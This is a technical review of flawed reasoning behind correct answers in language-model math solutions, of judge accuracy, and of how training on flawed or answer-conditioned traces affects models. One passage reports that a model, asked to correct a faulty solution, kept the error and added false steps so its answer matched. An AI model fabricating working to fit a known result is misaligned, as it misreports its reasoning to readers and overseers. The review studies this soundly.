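Model judges often fail to locate an error even when they know one exists. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models incorrect solutions and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 39.3% of solutions to harder ones, compared with 18.3% and 9.5% for random guessing. When GPT-4o was also given a correct reference solution, its accuracy rose only to 63.6% and 43.7%.

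One model, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, did worse when Srivatsa and colleagues had it use the reference to rewrite the faulty solution correctly before looking for the error. Its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 45.0% to 19.1%. In its rewrites, it often left the error in place and added more false steps later so that the final answer matched. Audits of correct-answer solutions could have a similar problem, because the judge always sees a right answer and may read the steps as leading to it.

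Srivatsa and colleagues found that a model's ability to solve a problem hardly predicted whether it could find the error in someone else's solution. Xia and colleagues, however, found that step verifiers detected errors better when they were trained from models that were better at math. The results are compatible because Xia and colleagues trained their verifiers on labelled errors, while Srivatsa and colleagues only prompted their models. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to prompt as a judge, and it is better to check the model's judgments against a hundred or so hand labels.

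### Rates for single solutions

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early count by hand. They checked solutions to MATH problems at five levels of difficulty from Minerva 62B, one of a family of Google models trained further on technical text. The model chose the most probable token at each step. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. Weighted by the model's accuracy at each level, the average was 8%.

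These rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers read about 20 correct solutions per level. At that sample size, finding six flawed solutions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52%, and finding none is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%. The individual rates are therefore imprecise, but the rise with difficulty is believable because the formula for the flawed share predicts it.

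Two years later, Xia and colleagues tested ten mathematical models built on LLaMA-2 and Mistral, using 100 solutions to each MATH problem and judging the steps with a verifier they had trained. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning ranged from 16.5% to 40.6%. It fell as accuracy rose, then levelled off at about 20%. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 answered 31.0% of problems correctly and WizardMath-70B answered 18.7%, but their flawed shares were 16.7% and 16.5%. Xia and colleagues concluded that the quality of reasoning steps had reached a bottleneck.

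The judge's errors could explain part of this floor. A judge that flags some sound solutions will report a positive share of flawed ones even for a model that never makes a mistake. Xia and colleagues checked two of the models by hand and found shares of 29.2% and 28.3%, close to the verifier's 29.8% and 31.3%. But they had also used those hand checks to help choose the verifier's threshold, so the agreement is not independent evidence. The agreement is also limited to shares near 30%. If the verifier catches 70% of flawed solutions, it must also flag about 13% of sound ones to report 30% when the true share is 30%. It would then report 20% when the true share was about 12%. The floor may be real, but the verifier's output alone is not enough to tell.

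### Rates when the model tries many times

For a pipeline that samples dozens of solutions per problem, the rate of flawed reasoning among correct answers the model rarely finds is more relevant than the rate among its correct first attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues drew 256 solutions to each problem. The most common answer was correct for 43.4% of problems, while pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 solutions has a correct final answer, was 84.5%. To see how many of the extra successes came from sound reasoning, they looked at problems where the most common answer was wrong and exactly one of the 256 solutions reached the correct answer. They read 25 of the 270 such solutions.

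One problem is to count the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. The correct method is to subtract the four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216) from the 226 integers. The model instead cubed 25 and 250, took logarithms, and counted from 4 to 7 to get four cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and got the right answer, 222.

Four of the 25 solutions were clear cases like this. Another two needed a diagram that the model could not read properly, four contained minor mistakes, and four skipped steps without explanation. The remaining 11 were sound. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the flawed share at roughly 30%. It would be 16% if only the clear cases counted, and 56% if all 14 solutions with any of these problems counted. They applied the 30% rate to problems solved only by repeated sampling and an 8% rate to the other solved problems. They estimated that at least 68% of problems had a sound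 solution, compared with 84.5% based on the answer check.

Wang and colleagues asked whether better ways of choosing among many samples would help. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Some methods generated whole solutions and used a reward model's scores to choose, either taking the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N) or adding up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer. Others searched for a solution step by step, guided by a step verifier. More samples generally raised accuracy, whether measured by checking only the final answer or by having people read the solutions, but the gap between the two measurements persisted for every method.

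The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks, and higher for general models than for mathematical ones. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower flawed share than Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. When only final answers were checked, far more AIME problems had at least one correct solution than best-of-N got right. The difference was much smaller when people also checked the reasoning, so many of the additional problems evidently had no sound solution for a better selector to find. A pipeline that keeps any sample with a correct final answer would still train on these problems.

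Mang and colleagues measured the same gap with more samples. Their answer-rewarded 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@1024 of 57.9% on AIME 2024, but only 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to approve the reasoning. Even 26.7% may be too high, because each additional flawed solution gives the judge another chance to approve one by mistake. A judge that misses 3% of flawed solutions will approve at least one of 20 independent flawed solutions to a problem about 45% of the time.

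### A challenge set for stronger models

To test whether larger models have the same problem, Mang and colleagues assembled 32 questions. For each one, their 4-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer at least once in 32 attempts, but every solution that reached it was flawed. They gave each question once to each of four leading models of 2025, and people checked all the responses.

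GPT-5 answered 29 questions correctly, and 4 of those solutions were flawed. The counts were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The selected questions all had a wrong route to the right answer that a weaker model takes, so β, the chance that a flawed trace passes, is unusually high, and the counts don't estimate how often the models reason badly in general. The experiment does show that much stronger models sometimes use such routes too. On one question about a triangular array of numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both computed terms until a value repeated, then declared the sequence periodic without proof.

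The ranking of the four models is uncertain. The 95% interval is 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and 30% to 67% for o4-mini, so these two probably differ, but models ranked next to each other might not. The rates also depend on how strict the labels are. At least two of GPT-5's four flaws were omitted cases. One solution did not cover the different orders in which four points could lie on a line, and another did not rule out a zero denominator when simplifying an equation. A team that excused both would record 2 flawed solutions out of 29 instead of 4.

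### Why the published rates are not comparable

| Source | Model | Solutions examined | Labeller | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues, 2022 | Minerva 62B | MATH, most probable solution | People | 8%; 30% at the hardest level |
| Lewkowycz and colleagues, 2022 | Minerva 62B | MATH, correct once in 256 samples | People | About 30% |
| Xia and colleagues, 2024 | Ten models on LLaMA-2 or Mistral | MATH, 100 samples per problem | Trained step verifier | 16.5% to 40.6% |
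| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | Two Qwen3-4B models | Four benchmarks, 4 samples per question | People | 14% (MATH) to 53% (OlympiadBench) |
| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | Challenge set, one sample | People | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Challenge set, one sample | People | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Challenge set, one sample | People | 11 of 26 (42%) |
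| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | o4-mini | Challenge set, one sample | People | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The table's rates of flawed reasoning on MATH, 8% for Minerva in 2022 and 14% for the Qwen3 models in 2025, are hard to compare. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at the model's most probable solution, whereas Mang and colleagues sampled four solutions at random, which brings in less likely and probably worse ones. Mang and colleagues also count a missing check for zero as a flaw, and Minerva was about 15 times larger. Any of these differences could account for the gap of six percentage points.

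How a benchmark phrases its questions also affects how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. Mao and colleagues needed answers that a program could check, so they turned some proof problems into questions with short answers, for example by replacing "prove that f(x) is at least 1" with "find the smallest value of f(x)". One of their problems asks for the smallest value of √((a+c)(b+d)) − √(ab) − √(cd) − 1 for non-negative a, b, c and d. Setting all four to zero gives the answer, −1. The difficult part is showing that no other choice goes lower, and a model can skip this without affecting its score. Always guessing the most frequent answer of each type, such as the most common number or "no", would get 33.0% of their problems right, and some of the models they tested scored below that.

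All these rates describe models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have a higher p on the same benchmarks, which should lower their flawed share there. But a team that trains a stronger model will give it harder problems, and p on those may be as low as it was for Minerva on level 5 of MATH.

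## What training on flawed solutions does to a model

To filter out flawed solutions, a person or a model has to read every solution, and the training set shrinks, mostly on hard problems. Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on what the team needs from the trained model, because flawed solutions can affect it in three ways.

| Effect | How to measure it | Who needs to care |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Correct final answers on problems like the training ones | Teams whose users see only the answer |
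| Soundness of the model's own traces | Flawed share among its correct answers | Teams whose users read the working, that monitor the model by its traces, or that will train on its solutions again |
| Transfer | Correct final answers on harder or unfamiliar problems | Teams whose model will meet problems unlike its training set |

Most experiments measure only answer accuracy and cover a single pass of training. Errors may have different effects when a model trains on its own output over repeated rounds.

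### Why flawed traces might do little harm

A solution with flawed reasoning and a correct answer shows the model a question, its right answer and the format of a worked solution, as well as some bad steps. If the model can get the answer mostly from the question, the bad steps may not matter much.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained models on correct and incorrect reasoning traces for questions answered from a supplied text. One data set, CoTemp QA, asks about events that overlap in time, such as where a man worked while he was at a certain university. A program wrote each training trace. A correct trace named the relation between the two events ("during") and quoted the sentence with the answer, while an incorrect one named a wrong relation and quoted a wrong sentence. Both ended in the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter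 model, answered 82.0% of test questions correctly after training on correct traces and 79.3% after training on incorrect ones. With 950 test questions, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Two smaller models did better with the incorrect traces. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% with incorrect traces and 52.9% with correct ones.

An experiment with mazes gave a more extreme result. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm (A*) exploring it, and the correct path. For a second model, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze had its own path but another maze's log. After 500,000 examples, the model trained on matching logs found a valid path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same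 kind, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on shuffled logs and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. Training with logs therefore helped a great deal, even when the logs contained no information about the mazes they were paired with.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue from such results that a trace can improve answers without meaning anything to a reader. They speculate that the tokens help the model fit the solutions. These three papers come from the same group at Arizona State University, so they do not independently confirm each other.

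*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports similar findings for mathematical solutions that end in wrong answers. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, then fine-tuned separate models on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. In mathematics, training on the wrong-answer solutions produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on the correct-answer solutions did.

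*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training sets, each with 594 solutions to GSM8K problems. Gemma-2-2B reached 29% accuracy after training on solutions written by people, 38% on a larger model's solutions with correct final answers, and 40% on that model's solutions with wrong final answers. The researchers think model-written text is easier to learn from because it resembles what the student model would write itself. As evidence, they had a model paraphrase human solutions to MATH problems without changing the reasoning, and training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 30% to 37%. A pipeline that trains a model on its own solutions already has this advantage.

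### Where soundness does change answer accuracy

In some of these experiments, correct traces didn't raise accuracy, so replacing them with incorrect ones couldn't remove a gain. When Bhambri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions and answers alone, it scored 82.9%, slightly above both models trained on traces. The result for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, a set of real search queries, is more informative because traces helped there. Accuracy was 3.4% without traces, 20.3% with incorrect ones and 26.3% with correct ones, so incorrect traces provided about three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the paper's seven comparisons.

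Experiments on wrong-answer solutions have a different weakness, because a wrong answer doesn't imply bad reasoning throughout. Chandra and colleagues read ten correct-answer and ten wrong-answer solutions from Gemma-2-27B. Four of the correct-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed, while six of the wrong-answer ones had only minor problems. One correct-answer solution double-counted some of the ways to choose four courses but still got the right total of 9. These samples are tiny, but they suggest the two sets may contain similar amounts of sound reasoning. If so, similar results from training on each set show that the final answer is a poor guide to a solution's quality, not that quality is unimportant.

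Accuracy did fall when the researchers made the reasoning much worse. They had the larger model write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached correct answers. As the flawed portion rose from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Training on solutions written by people gave 17%. These figures are the best accuracy in each training run, so all of them are biased upward. The deliberately flawed solutions also ended in wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from the answers rather than the reasoning.

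The same difficulty affects two other results that favour correct solutions. In the Countdown game, where the task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, Chandra and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct-answer solutions and 16% after training on wrong-answer ones. The answer in this game is the chain of operations itself, so a wrong answer means that the chain failed. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on traces from a reading-comprehension task and tested it on questions that invite stereotyped answers. On questions about age, it scored 46.8% before training, 75.6% after training on correct-answer traces, 63.7% on a mixture and 15.9% on wrong-answer traces. Training on wrong answers evidently did harm, but the researchers assumed that any trace with a right answer was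 valid, so the "correct" set would have included flawed traces that reached the right answer.

### Wrong working with the right answer

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested the combination that an outcome filter lets through. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on worked examples.) They used OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, and worked solutions from GSM8K. A program inserted one of six kinds of error that the researchers had seen in a model's own solutions, then recalculated the later steps so that the error carried through. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the training set, in three ways:

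- The trace and the final answer are both wrong.
- The trace is correct, but the final answer is wrong.
- The trace is wrong, but the final answer is correct.

In one problem, two thirds of the students in a class have brown eyes, and half of those have black hair. Six students have both, so the class has 6 × 2 × 3/2 = 18 students. A corrupted trace multiplies by 2 in the last step instead of dividing by 2, and gets 72. In the version with a wrong trace and a correct answer, the working ends at 72 but the final line gives 18. This miracle step may resemble some traces that a model writes when it has already seen the answer.

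Accuracy after supervised training, pooled over all three kinds of corruption, fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. These figures are pass@2, meaning the model had two attempts at each problem. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most damage and wrong traces with correct answers did the least, which suggests that the final answer influenced accuracy more than the reasoning did.

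Misra and colleagues give no separate accuracy figure for the wrong-trace, right-answer case, but we can estimate its range from the pooled average, which weights the three kinds of corruption equally. If this case still scores highest of the three when all the data are corrupted, it must score at least the average of 13.8%. It can't score more than three times that, 41.4%, because the other two can't score below zero. Wrong reasoning behind correct answers therefore lowered accuracy by between 2 and 30 points when every training solution had it. That range is too wide to show how much accuracy would fall if only 10% or 20% of the solutions were flawed.

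The researchers then trained each model further with GRPO, rewarding correct answers on the uncorrupted problems. Accuracy returned to about 60%, almost matching the 60.7% of a model that started from clean solutions. No model that started from corrupted solutions ended more than 1.8 points below the clean one. A model first trained on eight short examples that showed only the format and contained wrong sums reached 69.3% after GRPO, while GRPO with no supervised training reached 35.0%. The researchers conclude that supervised training mainly teaches the model how to lay out a solution and reinforcement learning teaches it to solve the problem. They suggest that strict checks on intermediate steps may matter less than correct answer checks during reinforcement learning.

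This is good evidence for a team that wants correct answers to easy problems and plans to run reinforcement learning anyway. The experiment used one small model on grade-school arithmetic, so the result may not hold for harder problems or larger models. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so a poor starting point could do more lasting harm where correct answers are rare. Without reinforcement learning after supervised training, the model does not recover.

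### What a filter removes along with the flaws

A model sometimes performs worse when trained on a filtered set than on the unfiltered one, which can look like evidence that flawed solutions are useful. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to write shorter traces. When trained on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. When trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The researchers conclude that incorrect solutions still teach useful reasoning.

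The difference comes from only a few problems. Each benchmark has 30 problems and every score is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model probably attempted each problem once. If so, the model trained on the unfiltered set solved 15 AIME problems and 16 HMMT problems, compared with 13 and 10 for the model trained on the filtered set. Even the larger gap, on HMMT, is only about 1.6 standard errors. Before either kind of training, the model scored much higher on AIME, at 73.3%.

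The filtered set was also less than half as large, but size may not be the main problem. In a separate test by Fan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 200 traces and 52.5% after training on 1,000. Kabra and colleagues also found that a fifth of their training traces worked about as well as all of them. A more likely cause is that filtering removed most of the hard problems, which have the longest traces. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the unfiltered set and 8,300 in the filtered one.

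*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* compares wrong-answer and correct-answer solutions in sets of nearly the same size, but the wrong-answer set probably has harder questions, because a model's wrong answers come mostly from problems that are hard for it. The harder questions may offset some of the damage from the errors in that set.

A filter that checks the reasoning would also change the mix of problems, because flawed solutions are more common on hard ones. In the illustrative pool from the previous section, a judge that rejects 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones would remove 12.5% of the solutions to easy problems and 30% of those to hard ones. A team can offset this by sampling and filtering more solutions to the hard problems, which takes more compute.

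### The soundness of the model's own traces

Training on incorrect traces makes a model's own traces worse, even when its answers hardly change. On CoTemp QA, the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.0% and 79.3% on answers. However, the version trained on correct traces identified the right relation between events in 60.0% of its own traces, compared with 21.6% for the version trained on incorrect traces. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, a smaller Llama model identified the type of question correctly 61.7% of the time after training on correct traces and 3.5% after training on incorrect ones.

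The difference is much smaller in the other half of the trace. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.1-8B still quoted the right sentence in 75.5% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the other version. Since its training traces always quoted a wrong sentence, either the model recovered the right one or the scoring of this step was lenient.

In the maze experiment, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on matching logs came with a valid log, compared with none from the model trained on shuffled logs. Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled only some of the logs in a set of 50,000 mazes. The more they shuffled, the less often the model's own logs were valid. But answer accuracy fell when they shuffled a small portion of the logs and rose again as they shuffled more, until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with no shuffling. They suggest that accuracy depends more on the traces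 being consistent with each other than on their being correct.

This matters for self-training because the training set is usually a mixture, with a minority of flawed solutions. A model trained only on irrelevant logs can learn to ignore their content, but it can't safely do so if most of the logs are useful. But real flawed solutions are at least about the right problem, so the accuracy loss from a small portion of shuffled logs may not carry over to them.

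Training only on sound solutions doesn't guarantee sound traces either. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on matching logs of up to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes that needed longer ones. Among its correct paths, the share with a valid log fell as the mazes got harder, from 87.9% for lengths it had trained on to 61.7% for logs of 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 51.8% for 4,000 to 4,500.

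Reinforcement learning on answers did not reliably repair the traces. One model trained on matching logs from mazes with loops. Over 140 checkpointed steps of GRPO, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model, trained on mazes without loops, improved its accuracy and kept its logs almost always valid. Misra and colleagues measured only final answers after GRPO, so their result doesn't show that the model recovered sound reasoning, despite the paper's title. Teams that need readable and correct reasoning should therefore measure how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning both before and after reinforcement learning.

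### Harder and unfamiliar problems

The available experiments mostly suggest that flawed solutions don't do the most harm on unfamiliar problems, even though a trick such as cancelling digits stops working there. However, none of these experiments directly tested solutions that rely on such tricks.

On mazes carved by a random walk, which differ from both training sets, the model trained on mazes with loops and matching logs found a valid path in 62.1% of cases, while the model trained with shuffled logs found one in 95.4%. Irrelevant logs may have worked better because a model that learns to write real search logs must produce a long sequence in which one mistake can invalidate the rest. Valmeekam and colleagues saw many logs reach the 32,000-token limit without a solution. This explanation probably applies less to ordinary mathematical solutions, which are much shorter and which the model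 often needs to find the answer.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on mathematical solutions by Qwen3-8B. Training on solutions with correct answers improved the model's mathematics but helped little on other reasoning tasks, while training on solutions with wrong answers produced broader gains. The solutions with wrong answers may contain a lot of good reasoning, as did those that Chandra and colleagues read. The result therefore supports keeping long, partly successful attempts at hard problems, but provides little evidence about solutions with no real derivation.

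Filtering training traces can improve results on hard problems if it targets a harmful feature. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared training on traces from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek traces were easier to fit but led to worse results, because the trained models copied a habit of starting new approaches and getting stuck in them. Removing the traces that branched most often improved scores by up to 5.1% on AIME 2025 and by 3.6% on average over five benchmarks. This filter selected traces by how they explored the problem, not by whether their steps were valid.

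### Whether the filter is worth its cost

In *Shape of Thought*, replacing 25% of the solutions with completely flawed ones lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH by five points, or about 0.2 points for each percentage point of flawed solutions. In the illustrative pool of 10,000 solutions, the judge would lower the flawed share from 11.5% to about 5.5%, which at that rate would raise accuracy by a little over one point. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the experiment's flawed solutions had wrong answers as well as bad reasoning. On a 500-question test, the standard error of a score near 23% is almost two points, so the team might not be able to detect the improvement. The judge would also have thrown away 885 sound solutions to remove 690 flawed ones.

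Reading every trace in full is therefore hard to justify for a team that only wants correct answers on familiar problems, particularly if reinforcement learning follows. Removing just the few solutions with no derivation takes less work and should capture some of the benefit. A team that needs sound reasoning has a much stronger reason to filter, because models copy the quality of the traces they train on. For transfer, the priority is to keep enough solutions to hard problems, and a filter that leaves too few could do more harm than the flaws it removes.

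A team can test this on its own data by training three models, one each on the unfiltered set, the filtered set and a random selection from the unfiltered set. The random selection should have as many solutions as the filtered set at each level of difficulty. If the model trained on the filtered set does better than the one trained on the random selection, the gain comes from removing flaws and not from a change in size or difficulty. Each version needs several runs, because changing only the random seed moved accuracy by more than four points in the formal geometry work described earlier. The team should compare the models' answers on familiar and harder problems. It should also hand-label a sample of each model's solutions that reach the correct answer, and compare the share with flawed reasoning.

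## Generating solutions with and without showing the answer

Self-training pipelines need solutions to hard problems, but a model often fails every attempt at them. One remedy that takes little compute is *answer-shown* generation, in which the prompt includes the correct answer and asks for a trace that leads to it. In *answer-blind* generation, the prompt contains only the problem, as it will when people use the trained model. Both methods can produce training sets with the same problems and the same correct answers, but the models trained on them can differ greatly.

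### STaR's rationalization step

The STaR loop trains the model only on problems it already solves, so progress stalls once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model a second attempt at each failed problem, with the correct answer as a hint. In their CommonsenseQA prompts, for example, they wrote "(CORRECT)" next to the right option. If the new solution ended in the correct answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, so the model trained on it as if it had written it from the question alone. They called this step *rationalization*, a word now used whenever a model writes a solution toward an answer it has been given.

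In 2022, rationalization raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. With it, the model also learned sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, a gain of about eight test questions.

Showing the answer led to solutions for few additional problems, which limited both the gain and any harm. Rationalized traces made up about a tenth of the final CommonsenseQA training set. On GSM8K, they covered 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37, while more than 5,000 remained unsolved. GPT-J usually couldn't write a solution that reached the right answer even when the prompt contained it. Current models are much better at this, so solutions written with the answer shown can now make up a large part of the training set.

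Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness to solve more problems without showing the model the answer. This produced more correct answers reached through bad reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. It was also slow, since ten samples take about ten times as long as one.

### An experiment that changes only the prompt

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of showing the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote two solutions to each problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a solution with the correct answer, and used the first such solution from each prompt. They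 then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the solutions written without seeing the answer and another on those written after seeing it, with the same training settings and only the problem as input.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, the original model scored 95.2%. The answer-blind copy scored 95.1% and the answer-shown copy 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points averaged over three random seeds (range 15.6 to 16.6). On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, a loss of 27.2 points computed from unrounded scores. The loss was 4.9 points on GSM8K, and there was no loss on the easiest level of MATH-500. Because answer-blind training barely changed the model's performance, nearly all of the loss is damage to abilities the model already had.

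The answer-shown traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which could have explained the result. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained again. This model scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause. The median answer-blind trace first stated the answer about halfway through, so the cuts probably removed mostly rechecking.

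The table compares these results with the researchers' other variants of the experiment. Points lost are measured against answer-blind traces for the same problems, and the last two rows come from a single seed.

| Training traces | MATH-500 accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 95.1% | — |
| Answer-blind, cut to matching length | 95.0% | 0.1 |
| Answer shown, asked to reach it | 78.9% | 16.2 |
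| Answer shown, derive-first prompt | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Answer shown, final-check prompt | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer shown, out-of-band prompt | 94.3% | 0.7 |
| Answer shown, asked to reach it; answer appears early | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Answer shown, asked to reach it; answer appears late | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The result also holds for programming and for traces from other models. For programming problems, the researchers showed Qwen3-8B a reference solution and kept only code that passed the tests. The trained model's pass rate on the MBPP+ benchmark was 58.8%, compared with 68.3% after answer-blind training, although the gap varied from 5.3 to 11.9 points between seeds. Answer-shown traces from two other model families, Nemotron and GLM, lowered a Qwen3-8B student's MATH-500 score by 14.8 and 10.2 points, respectively.

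### How an early answer does the damage

Lee and colleagues measured the *answer-first rate*, the fraction of traces in which the correct answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-shown ones. The answer appears early in some answer-blind traces presumably because the model solves some problems quickly and then checks its work, and because a short answer such as 2 can appear early by chance.

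The researchers then divided the 935 answer-shown traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a model on each group. Training on the first group lowered the score by 29.8 points, and training on the second lowered it by 8.6. Because the two groups contained different problems, the researchers also trained a model on the answer-blind traces for each group's problems. These models scored 94.0% and 94.8%, which rules out the choice of problems as the main cause of the gap. The 21.2-point gap between the two drops comes from one seed, and the average gap over three seeds was 16.9 points.

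From each early-answer trace, the researchers removed the line that first stated the answer, typically about 300 characters or 1.4% of the trace, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, recovering most of the loss. Much of the remaining reasoning must therefore have been usable for training, even though the model wrote it while it could see the answer.

A likely explanation is that, in the training example, the early line states the answer right after the question, before any reasoning has derived it. Fine-tuning can't teach the model to derive that answer so early, but it can teach it to write some answer at that point and argue toward it. At test time, this first guess is often wrong. The students' outputs fit this explanation. The answer-shown student stated its final answer early in 48.7% of all its traces and 74.2% of its wrong solutions, while the answer-blind student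 did so in 36.5% of all its traces. The answer-shown student also gave no usable answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student.

This measure has a weakness, because the answer-shown student also wrote longer traces, so 20% of a trace covered more text. When the researchers instead looked at a fixed number of characters, on problems that all the students had solved, the gap in early answers shrank from 9.4 points to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

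### The instruction matters more than the answer

The answer-shown prompts in the table all contain the answer but give different instructions. The derive-first prompt told the model to work from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, which lowered the answer-first rate to 36.0% and the loss to 4.3 points. Two neutral prompts, called final-check and out-of-band, lowered the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points. Asking the model to reach the given answer therefore caused most of the loss.

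The two smallest losses may be slightly understated. Lee and colleagues trained those models with a different memory setting, under which an answer-blind model scored 96.2% with the one seed they ran. The neutral-prompt models scored about two points lower than that. The prompts were also tested only on problems that Qwen3-8B could already solve without the answer. A neutral prompt may work well on these problems because the model hardly uses the answer. If so, it would also help with few of the problems the model can't solve.

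Telling a model to hide the answer may not stop its reasoning from depending on that answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied chat requests, where the "answer" is an entire reference reply. They measured the trace's dependence on the reply by how much seeing the reply reduced a model's uncertainty about each next word of the trace. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the reply's words appeared in the trace, but dependence rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their scale. It fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote a skeleton of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the value, and then filled it in.

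This result seems to conflict with the success of the derive-first prompt, but that prompt asked for a fresh derivation as well as a delayed answer, and a number is much easier to ignore than a full reply.

### Why an outcome filter cannot tell the traces apart

An answer-blind trace is a sample from P(trace | question), the distribution the trained model will have to use. An answer-shown trace is a sample from P(trace | question, answer), where the answer is part of the prompt. In ordinary probability theory, conditioning on the answer should do no harm. Bayes' rule gives

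P(trace | question, answer) = P(trace | question) · P(answer | question, trace) / P(answer | question).

Sampling solutions without showing the model the answer, then keeping those that reach the correct answer, draws from the model's distribution over solutions conditioned on that answer. Putting the answer in the prompt draws from a different distribution, so it isn't just a faster way to get the same training set. A model asked to explain a known result writes an explanation, which looks different from an attempt to find the result.

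In the main experiment, both training sets contained the same 935 problems with the same correct answers, so an outcome filter would have treated them identically. A step verifier might also miss the difference, as it can with the unfaithful traces described earlier.

Showing the answer also weakens the filter against invalid reasoning. The filter works only to the extent that β, a flawed trace's chance of passing, is lower than α, and a flawed trace can end with the correct answer by copying it from the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues noticed this even in addition, where mistakes in the working were less likely to produce a wrong sum once the model had been given the answer.

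On the hard problem from the earlier table, with p = 0.05 and α = 0.95, raising β from 0.05 to 0.95 would raise the flawed share from 50% to 95%. Showing the answer may also help the model reason well, but p would have to rise to 0.5 to bring the flawed share back to 50%.

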